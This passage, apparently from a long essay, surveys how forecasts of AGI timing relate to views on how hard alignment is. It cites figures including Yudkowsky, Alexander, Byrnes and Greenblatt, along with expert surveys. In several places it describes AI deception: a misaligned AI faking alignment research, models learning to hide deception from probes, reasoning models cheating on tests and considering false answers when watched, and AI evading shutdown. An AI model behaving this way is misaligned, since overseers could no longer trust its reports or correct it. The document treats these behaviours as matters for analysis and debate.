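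Soares's point about order is also a problem for this plan. An AI that can speed up alignment research can probably speed up other AI research too, and a company has to choose how to use it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve the central technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Both men left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His departure illustrates how someone can be hopeful that people *could* solve alignment and much less hopeful that a particular company *will*, but it isn't evidence that his technical arguments were wrong.

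### Could an early arrival be safer?

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff that follows is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. They thought that if AGI came early, companies could coordinate more easily, and a slow takeoff would be more likely because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

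An overhang is a stock of computing power that already exists when someone finds out how to use it for AGI. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and AGI needs only one more idea. If the idea came ten years from now, the first people to have it could run about a thousand times as many copies of their AI at once as they could today, and it might improve very quickly. If the idea came now, further progress would have to wait for factories to make more chips, and people would have time to study each system before the next one. In 2016, Christiano had named a large stock of available computing power as a danger.

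The hardware overhang argument is simplest if AGI depends on a missing idea. If scaling is enough, AGI comes roughly when somebody can afford the training run, so less hardware lies idle. An overhang could still build up if companies held back. In September 2023 Belrose argued against proposals to pause AI development because chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so AI would jump ahead when the pause ended.

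Critics objected that hurrying certainly gives up years of preparation for only the possibility of a slower takeoff. They also argued that success with AI attracts money to chip-making, so hurrying may create the hardware it was supposed to get ahead of. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, critics pointed out that this fitted poorly with his company's worry about an overhang. Another objection was that a company that hurries may push its rivals to do the same, making coordination harder.

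Forethought's expectation that late arrival and slow takeoff go together is compatible with OpenAI's view, because the two claims answer different questions. If people learn that AGI has arrived early without any special effort, they have reason to think that each step up in intelligence is easy, and so to expect a fast takeoff. OpenAI was asking what would happen if people deliberately brought the date forward. Hurrying could slow the takeoff compared with waiting, even if an early arrival is evidence that takeoff will be fast.

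OpenAI's argument also gives no reason to think alignment is easy. Someone who thinks it is very hard could accept the argument and want AGI early, so that researchers have working systems to learn from for longer. The argument is less attractive to someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks the lessons from weak systems won't carry over to strong ones. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to like the conclusion, which is grounds for checking the argument carefully but not for rejecting it.

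### How near dates came to suit both sides

Many people brought their expected dates forward in these years, but they did not uniformly become more pessimistic or more optimistic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, became alarmed as he shortened his estimate. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was thirty to fifty years away or more, and now said five to twenty years, without much confidence.

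Barnett's views moved in the opposite direction. *Replies to Ancient Tweets* records that in March 2022 he disputed the claim that there were hardly any arguments for expecting AI after 2100, and pointed to some of his own. Looking back on his 2023 essay, he called language models general AIs, so by his usage AGI had already arrived. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed views that made him more optimistic than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

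Davis's two characters don't disagree about dates either. When Simplicia talks about what to do with the technology over the next month, year or decade, Doomimir interrupts with "If we have a decade". She later admits that the end might not be far away. Her hope and his despair both come from what they think the systems are like.

Leike and Yudkowsky were comparing language models with different alternatives. Leike compared them with agents that had learned everything from games, and thought it lucky that language models were trained on human writing instead. Yudkowsky compared them with a design that people understood, whereas nobody could read the numbers that made up a language model. GPT-4 made both men think AGI was more likely to grow out of language models. Leike therefore had reason to welcome the same news that made Yudkowsky more pessimistic, and neither needed to change his mind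 about how the alternatives compared.

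## 2025–2026: four combinations of views now held

By 2025 most people who wrote about the dangers of AI expected AGI to grow out of language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of the people working on alignment, safety and governance held this view. People in this majority disagreed about how hard such an AI would be to align. A minority, including Byrnes, expected AGI to need a method nobody had invented, and they also disagreed about how hard it would be to align.

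### Soon, from present methods, and very hard to align

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a near-future scenario told almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario, AI agents become good at programming, take over most AI research, and produce a superintelligence by the end of 2027. There are two endings. In one, the leading company carries on with a model it has reason to distrust, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down, returns to a model whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control. A few months of caution separate the two endings, so the scenario presents alignment as very hard to achieve in a rush, but not hopeless.

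The group later moved its forecasts past the dates in the story. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander says he mostly defers to its current estimates, not to the earlier dates in *AI 2027*. He also prefers Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because Kokotajlo's require a long argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the search for better algorithms, and Alexander can't entirely follow it.

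Yudkowsky and Soares made a more pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its central argument has roughly three steps:

1. If people train an AI by anything like current methods, it will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rated behaviour.
2. The world such an AI would most like to bring about would be worth nothing to people.
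3. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over and bring that world about.

None of these steps depends on a date, so the argument, if sound, applies equally to a superintelligence built with similar methods in 2027 or in 2060. Extra years help only if people use them to find a different method or agree not to build superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares asked governments for an international halt. The argument does depend on the paradigm, so someone could accept all of it and still be hopeful about an AI whose builders understood its goals.

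Critics have mostly attacked the inference from strange drives to disaster. One comparison is with image classifiers. Researchers can make a classifier label a gorilla as a school bus by changing the picture in ways that would fool no human. The classifier is alien in that sense, yet it sorts ordinary pictures well. An AI with odd motives would likewise behave oddly in some situations, but it would cause a catastrophe only if it went wrong in the situations that matter, and did so by seizing power.

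In the second step, the AI also remakes the whole world to suit itself. An AI with that much power would need almost perfect values, but developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions and accept correction. Nobody has shown that a small flaw in an assistant's motives would stop it from accepting correction. A serious reply is that an AI that pursues long-term goals inventively has reasons to gather power and avoid being switched off, whatever its goals are. The critics accept that this is the core of the problem, but they think developers may be able to remove those reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will not manage it with anything like current methods.

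### Soon, from present methods, and manageable with effort

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but he is more hopeful about alignment than most people who think about AI safety. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main evidence is the exponential growth of AI models' "time horizon", which the evaluation group METR measures. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. He allows for later dates because AI might lack a proper memory, or the world might run short of computing power around 2028.

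He estimates the danger at what he calls the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies took only as much care as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate people. He puts the chance at 20% with the care companies actually take, so he estimates that deliberate safety work lowers it by 30 percentage points.

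If these AIs don't want to eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent loss, such as a dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. His p(doom) is therefore 20% if "doom" means extinction and 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) if it means any permanent loss.

Like Barnett and Leike, Alexander is optimistic largely because of language models. He also draws hope from an unpleasant discovery, emergent misalignment. Researchers found that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it malicious in unrelated areas. This suggests that a model represents "good" and "evil" as broad packages, so training it to be good in some respects may make it good in others. But training for competence pushes a model towards achieving its goals by any means, and he doesn't know which influence will be stronger.

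He shares Leike's hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. The least intelligent AI that could solve alignment might be no cleverer than the best human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies of it to do the equivalent of centuries of work. People can use it if it arrives before any AI that could take over. Alexander sees two weaknesses in this plan. Companies train AI mainly on tasks with clear right answers, but part of alignment is philosophical and lacks such answers. A misaligned AI might also deliberately fail while pretending to work on the problem.

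His answer to the second worry is that a misaligned AI would want a successor that shared its own goals, so it would have to do good alignment research for itself and give people a faked version. Faking results is harder than doing nothing, and people might catch it by reading the AI's internal states or by offering rival AIs a reward for the real results. The argument holds only if the AI wants to build a successor and the people checking it can recognise a fake.

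In the future Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031. Automated researchers improve the "probes" that detect deception inside a network, while some companies unwisely train their models against the probes, which teaches the models to hide deception. People narrowly win this contest, which Yudkowsky had described in 2022 and expected them to lose. Alexander admits that he may be optimistic because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

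Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety also assumes that the present paradigm will continue. If it does, researchers can test their methods on today's models and expect much of what they learn to carry over to later ones, as Christiano argued in 2016.

Even people close to this work don't agree that the hard part is over. Evan Hubinger, who compared proposals for safe AI at MIRI in 2020, now leads an alignment team at Anthropic. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes him as saying he doesn't expect people to fail if the job is only to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. It replies that people will probably die even in this easy case unless governments and companies take the risk more seriously. In a 2025 essay, Hubinger argued that current models are fairly well aligned, but that alignment remains unsolved because the hard cases, such as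 systems whose work people can't check, have barely arrived.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* takes a middle position, estimating that alignment needs more years of labour than the steam engine did and probably fewer than the Apollo programme. Unlike Alexander, its author isn't comfortable with letting AGI align itself unsupervised. On this view, alignment is a large engineering project that has started late, so the main cause for alarm is that AGI may arrive early.

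### Byrnes: a method nobody has invented, and very hard to align

Byrnes expects superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years" (2030 to 2050, counting from June 2025), though he adds that nobody knows. He doesn't think language models will get there with more data, more reinforcement learning or better tools, but says he won't argue for this in the essay. As an illustration, he says that groups of people found companies and travel to the Moon without help from any other species, whereas the AI systems of 2025 needed people to assign tasks and keep a project on course.

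He does argue that a better method exists. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about a hundred million similar units, and he considers it a single general learning system. Nobody knows how it works. If any of the dozens of published theories were complete, somebody could turn it into a program that learned languages and ran businesses. The design must also be fairly simple, because the instructions for the whole brain fit into the genome. This is a good argument that people still have something important to discover about learning, but it isn't evidence that language models can't reach the same abilities in another way.

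He thinks the new method will need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need two million seconds, or about 23 days, which roughly agrees with his guess of a couple of weeks.

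If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build superintelligence once the method was known, and governments would learn little from watching the largest data centres. He also fears that campaigns against language models help researchers looking for a replacement, who can say that they dislike language models too and describe their own work as more "controllable" or "robust".

Byrnes and the *AI 2027* group both expect a takeoff measured in months or a couple of years, but for opposite reasons. He explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

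rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the AI further.

Byrnes reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years of research to get from impressive AI to superintelligence. People could not do that much research quickly, so the takeoff is fast only because AI does the work. He guesses that his own paradigm would need between zero and thirty person-years for the same step. Fifteen people could do thirty person-years of research in two years, without self-improving AI of the sort Yudkowsky once planned.

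His figure is so low because he thinks a brain-like system would gain most of its ability before anyone noticed. A language model starts from human writing, which makes it useful early but limits how capable it can become. A brain-like system would resemble AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled person, and very little more to take it far beyond. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to appear before companies have made any serious use of its weaker versions, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. Researchers would have to work out how to align it while it still seemed irrelevant.

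### How much imitation protects people

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes tries to estimate how much of language models' ability comes from imitation. He imagines asking a model for a difficult proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after the model has learned to predict text, 1% after training on people's ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The numbers are mostly made up. By these numbers, imitation improves the chance by about 47 factors of ten and everything else by two and a half, so imitation accounts for roughly 95% of the improvement. Byrnes says 99%, which a small change in his guesses would also give.

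He then sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds. Some of it is nice and stays nice, some is nice until there is an opportunity to do something worse, and the rest is rude or muddled. If, for illustration, the proportions after imitation are 40%, 2% and 58%, the ratio of real to false niceness is twenty to one. Training on people's ratings removes the rude and muddled behaviour but leaves that ratio unchanged, because raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart. The ratio was favourable to begin with only because the model had learned by imitating people.

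Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards success by any means, so Byrnes expects it to shift the ratio in the wrong direction. Companies might improve the trade-off by fixing tests that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate the loss of honesty.

This also matters to people who disagree with him about language models. If such models become superintelligent, he expects it to happen through much more reinforcement learning and continuous learning on the job, which would remove the reasons today's models behave well. So he would remain pessimistic even if he were wrong about the paradigm. His argument linking the paradigm to the difficulty of alignment is about where an AI's abilities come from, so it applies more strongly to a language model the less that model relies on imitation.

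He has little hope of using AI to solve the problem. He thinks that by the time a brain-like AI could contribute to alignment research, it could easily finish inventing superintelligence, which would need only a few more rounds of improvement. He also doubts that a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one by checking a small sample of its decisions. If the stronger AI has spent six months planning a company, each decision depends on everything it has learned in that time, and the checker would have to learn it all too.

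Yet he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about technical alignment. Evolution shaped people's drives, and those drives shaped what people came to want. Programmers could write a brain-like AI's drives directly, which would remove one of the two steps at which things can go wrong. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about the final result, as people who want to be good friends do, and this would give its makers more acceptable targets to aim at. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had never denied this, and that an AI might fail to pass such preferences on to the successors it builds.

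### Greenblatt's case for a slower change

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that even a very different paradigm would arrive gradually. In his view, somebody will have a weak, inefficient version before anyone has a good one, and companies will combine that version with language models. He expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He points out that the core of a modern language model fits into a thirty-page guide, but it still took years of work to make it good.

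Greenblatt also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. AlphaZero gained about two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computation, where one standard deviation is a typical player's distance from the average. For AI that matches top experts generally, Greenblatt expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Gaining three standard deviations would then take around 300 times as much computation, compared with 6 to 30 times at AlphaZero's rate. If computing power becomes the bottleneck, the change will last long enough for people to notice and respond.

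Greenblatt and Byrnes also differ over alignment. Greenblatt accepts that a different kind of AI could behave very differently, but expects many existing techniques to carry over, including training on people's ratings and methods for interpreting networks. Byrnes answers that training on ratings only selects among behaviours a language model already has. He argues that a brain-like AI would have to learn all its behaviour from its reward, which would give it a strong incentive to find behaviours that fool the raters. Nobody has a brain-like AI on which to test either claim.

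### Does a missing idea mean a late date?

One reader of Byrnes's essay took its premise as good news, arguing that people fear AGI is near because language models have succeeded. If those models are a dead end, the reader saw no special reason to expect another breakthrough within ten years. Someone else replied that the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, which would let many more people afford experiments on that scale. This person still put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if progress with language models stalled.

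Alexander made a more general argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He relied on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, if *a* years have passed since the last big advance, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years for the next one is *a* / (*a* + *t*). The chance that the next advance has arrived is therefore 25% when *t* is a third of *a*, and 50% when *t* = *a*. Alexander gives the figures for 25% and 50%, and the last column uses the same formula.

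| Advance of the same size as | Years since then, in 2026 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, the design behind language models (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

The first two date columns support his point that someone who insists on a new paradigm should still take the next five years seriously. The last column shows that the same rule is also compatible with a long wait. The rule uses one interval in each row, which depends on which inventions count as big, and it assumes that a single advance will be enough. Alexander replies that the number of AI researchers is growing so fast that the next advance should come sooner than the rule predicts.

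Alexander adds that companies already have other ideas and will try them as soon as language models stop improving. He therefore expects any new paradigm to start where the old one stopped and to improve at about the same rate. Byrnes also thinks a missing idea could arrive soon, but he expects a sharp break in the trend. If Alexander is right, people who extrapolate from language models would have a usable forecast even if they are wrong about the paradigm, whereas on Byrnes's view that forecast would be almost useless.

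Language models might also help to find their own replacement. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a forum member's regular record of their views, still holds that the transformer won't lead to transformative AI. But after seeing Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and others like it, the writer leaned towards the near end of a range of two to ten years, because such models would speed up the search. A commenter on *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* expected research to go only 1.5 to 2 times as fast, not ten times, because the missing ideas have to come from somebody thinking very hard. If the search would take twenty years at the present pace, the commenter's estimate would shorten it to between ten and thirteen years, and a tenfold speed-up to two.

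Sometimes a person's forecast depends on whom they have been talking to. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a participant says that his median date for superintelligence was decades away when he had been talking to certain sceptical colleagues, and less than ten years away when he had been talking to Kokotajlo. He also had reasons for moving towards the shorter dates, including the release of o1, which suggested to him that the big companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped working. But a forecast that changes this much after a conversation is weak evidence about AI, and when friends agree on all three questions it is hard to tell how many of them worked out the answers separately.

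### Slower or different, and less alarming

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Byrnes that language models won't lead to AGI. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic, expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

The design LeCun proposed in 2022 is close to what Byrnes fears. One part of the system learns to predict what will happen in the world, another scores the predicted results, and a third picks the actions with the best score. The designers build in some of the scoring. This reassures LeCun, who thinks people can write guardrails into the objectives and has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Byrnes thinks nobody knows what reward function to write for a design of this general kind.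 They agree on the paradigm but disagree completely about how hard it is to align. LeCun needs to explain how the guardrails would survive an intelligent search for ways around them, which was Yudkowsky's question about the cauldron.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect less of AI for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate the invention of new methods from the slower process of turning them into products and reorganising work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, even if it improves rapidly on tests. They think people can control it mostly by familiar means, such as monitoring it, limiting its permissions and making society more resilient.

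Alexander accepts that technologies are hard to spread. Personal computers took about twenty years to reach most jobs that could use them. AI has spread faster so far and could eventually help to install itself. He therefore gives even odds that AI will do half of knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it. But he also gives even odds that AI will surpass the greatest human experts in most fields within four years. On his figures, superhuman AI will probably exist in laboratories before ordinary AI has finished spreading through offices.

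Slow adoption is less reassuring if one system inside one company could be dangerous than if, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, an AI needs wide access to the economy before it can do great harm. Byrnes disagrees with them about what adoption involves. He thinks a real AGI would need no special development for a new job, just as a person needs no redesigned brain to learn a new trade.

Some sceptics go much further than either pair of views requires. One argued in 2025 that the chance of AGI by 2032 was below 0.1%, on a definition that required AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does. Another participant, who also thought that language models wouldn't scale to AGI, objected that nobody could justify such confidence about seven years of research.

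### What newer results changed

The evidence on capability has favoured people who expected present methods to keep working. In January 2026 METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, had a time horizon of 214 minutes. In May it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least sixteen hours, about the longest its tasks could reliably measure. Byrnes claims that language models will never manage large projects by themselves, and said in 2025 that people would find out "quite soon" whether he was right. Longer horizons are some evidence against his claim, but they don't refute it, because a well-defined sixteen-hour task is still far from founding a company.

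Byrnes kept his view of where the abilities come from. In mid-2026 he published *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, and a critic answered that nobody could say how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes the niceness a model gets from human writing. The reply was that this can't be worked out from first principles, but that people now have some data. Proof that 99% of a model's goals came from imitation would have somewhat reassured the critic, who thought only a weaker claim was defensible. On that claim, a model gets its basic concepts from text, along with many odd associations, and reinforcement learning then reshapes them to varying degrees.

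In 2025 Byrnes cited reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated much more than their predecessors, as he would expect from more training that rewards success. A milder explanation is that some of the tests used in training were faulty, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that models could pass them by cheating. If cheating falls as companies repair the tests, people who think alignment is manageable will have been right about this part of it. If models trained on sound tests still cheat, Byrnes's fear that models grow less honest as they grow more competent will be more credible. Neither result would change the expected arrival date.

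One of Christiano's hopes in 2022 was that AI systems would reason in a form people can read, and such reasoning was one of MIRI's few reasons to welcome language models. A transcript that OpenAI published in 2025 shows how readable reasoning can fail. In it, a model considers whether to give a false answer in a test, and its intelligible remarks about being watched appear among long strings of repeated words that make no sense. People who think of these systems as alien minds will see this as confirmation. The transcript also shows people catching a model considering a false answer, which is easier while part of its reasoning is still in plain language.

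In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and many people took this as a sign of how hard alignment would be. Anyone who became more pessimistic then should have become a little more hopeful each time a later chatbot behaved reasonably. How much more depends on whether they expect a dangerous AI to behave badly early, since an AI clever enough to take over might also be clever enough to wait. Alexander thinks current failures look bizarre and uncoordinated, not like those of an AI waiting for its moment. He gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, some AI disaster will frighten the public as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did.

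## What surveys show about whether the beliefs go together

The people in the earlier sections explained their views in writing. Finding out how common their combinations of beliefs are requires asking many people the same questions and checking which answers each person gave together. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers and forecasters, but most asked only when AGI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is, and reported the two sets of answers separately.

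### Heninger's check for a general feeling of doom

Heninger got his idea from a survey on climate change. Climate experts who expected severe damage and had little confidence in efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering (the deliberate cooling of the planet) than their less worried colleagues. He thought this was backwards, because people who expect the usual remedies to fail should be more willing to study others. He guessed that an overall feeling of doom shaped all their answers. Another explanation is that experts who badly want to cut emissions think geoengineering would make cuts less likely.

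His nine questions about AI were:

- when someone will develop AGI, and how abrupt the takeoff will be
- whether an AI with slightly wrong values would still be good, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to make an AI accept correction
- whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment
- how hard it is to design good rules for AI research, and how hard it is to enforce them

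As an exercise, he suggested picking a gloomy or a hopeful answer to each question at random and trying to write a plausible future that fits. With nine questions, there are 512 combinations. If almost everyone's answers were all gloomy or all hopeful, he would suspect that the answers came from a single feeling.

None of the nine questions is about the paradigm, so a correlation would be hard to interpret. If people who expect AGI soon also tend to think alignment is hard, the reason could be general pessimism, or it could be a shared belief that AGI will come from deep learning and that deep learning is hard to align, as in the invented example at the start. Comparing only people who agree about the paradigm would help to separate these explanations. Christiano's views suggest another test. Heninger cites him as thinking that an early AGI and a fast takeoff are unlikely to go together.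 Among people who expect AGI early, those persuaded by his argument would expect a gradual takeoff, while those answering from general pessimism would expect a sudden one.

Heninger made a rough check using AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. He compared three pairs of answers:

1. the year by which a person gave human-level AI a 50% chance, and the probability that technology would progress ten times faster two years after it arrived
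2. the probability of human-level AI within twenty years, and the probability that vastly smarter AI would follow within two years
3. the probability of human-level AI within ten years, and the probability that people would lose control of it and become extinct

None of the pairs looked correlated to him. He didn't know whether the respondents had worked out each answer separately or had hardly any picture of the future. All three pairs include a date, so his check doesn't show whether views on the paradigm go with views on difficulty. He also gave no figures, and a weak correlation is easy to miss by eye.

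His suspicion was about AI safety researchers, but for them he had only a chart of answers to two questions. It suggested a correlation, with most people near one extreme or the other. The chart came with a warning that it was full of "huge outrageous errors", and he did not treat it as strong evidence.

### How one forecaster's risk depends on the date

A forecaster can also say how they think the risk depends on when AGI arrives. In September 2022 Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, gave a probability of existential catastrophe for each period in which AGI might arrive.

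| AGI arrives | Probability of this date | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The total matches his initial overall estimate of about 50%. The risk falls by only 20 percentage points from the earliest period to the latest because he saw three ways to avoid a catastrophe and thought extra time would help only moderately with each.

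He gave a 10% chance that alignment would turn out to be fairly easy, so that common-sense precautions would be enough and the date would hardly matter. He gave another 20% to success through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems. A later AGI would help here by giving the field more time to grow, but it might also leave researchers less time to study powerful systems. He gave the last 20% to success through technical work combined with strong governance that slowed AI down. He wasn't sure whether a later date would help with this. It would probably bring more warning incidents, but the leading developers by then might not care about alignment, which would make cooperation harder.

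Lifland gave a 37% chance that AGI would arrive before 2040. By his figures, learning that AI had caused a catastrophe should raise that chance only to about 41% (0.2085 / 0.5045), so for him a high p(doom) was compatible with almost any arrival date. He called the forecast exploratory and a rough translation of his intuitions, and the even five-point steps in his figures also suggest this.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, put a similar question to a large panel. The panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), includes 339 experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people alive within five years. *Forecasting Major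 Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers as follows.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress up to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the panel's forecast, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. In Lifland's forecast, the risk is only a third higher if AGI arrives in 2025–2030 than if it arrives after 2060. Part of the contrast is arithmetic, because Lifland's risk for the later arrival is 45%, which can't increase fivefold. Lifland's figures are also conditional on AGI arriving, whereas in the panel's slow scenario AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and AI that could cause such a catastrophe might still not exist by 2100.

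Both optimistic and pessimistic panellists said that faster progress was riskier because governments and society would have less time to adapt. This reason concerns the direct effect of time on p(doom) rather than how difficult alignment is.

### Averages that moved together

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered almost the same questions as before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years earlier than respondents had in the previous round, fourteen months before, depending on the wording of the question.

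AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, nearly two years after collecting the answers. It had written to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers in the first survey saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That year moved to 2059 in the second survey, 2047 in the third and 2042 in the fourth.

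The researchers also became more worried. When AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

Earlier average dates and higher average risk estimates don't show that researchers grew more worried because they expected AI sooner, since both averages can change even if no individual changes both answers. Suppose everyone in a group initially puts the risk at 5%. Half of them then come to expect AI ten years sooner, while the other half raise their risk estimate to 15%. The average date is now five years earlier and the average risk five points higher.

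A person-by-person comparison would also depend on which date AI Impacts used. When it asked the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for every task. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. A researcher might therefore seem to expect AGI early on one question and late on the other, with the same risk estimate for both dates.

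### Two camps that mostly agree about AI by 2100

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on AI. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recruited through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks all 22 read, made forecasts and debated. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

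At the start of the debate, the median sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Not all of this small convergence came from the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

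The two camps hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100. They defined it as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically important areas of thinking, and the median sceptic gave it a 90% chance, against 88% for the median concerned participant. So someone can be almost certain of powerful AI this century and still put the risk of catastrophe at about one in a thousand. The camps could also have disagreed about when it would arrive, with one expecting it in 2040, for example, and the other in 2080.

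They disagreed far more about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement over AI risk partly to these different timelines, and partly to different views of how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Of these questions, only the one about goals is close to the question of how hard alignment is.

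The study is unusual because participants said how their own beliefs were linked. For each of a set of short-term questions, most of them due to be resolved by 2030, they estimated the long-term risk if the answer was yes and if it was no. In the report's example of a question that is quite informative by the study's standards, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and the chance of a "yes" at 20%. A "yes" would lower the risk estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%.

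One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Many questions about AI's abilities and economic effects mattered even less. The concerned group cared most about questions on alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. News of rapid progress might therefore change when both camps expect advanced AI to arrive without bringing their views of the risk much closer.

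The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* does not measure how participants' answers to its short-term questions go together. The institute has published each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias in *adversarial-collab*, so others can examine them. But it chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their forecasts can't show how often such views go together among AI researchers in general.

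### Surveys that asked about the paradigm

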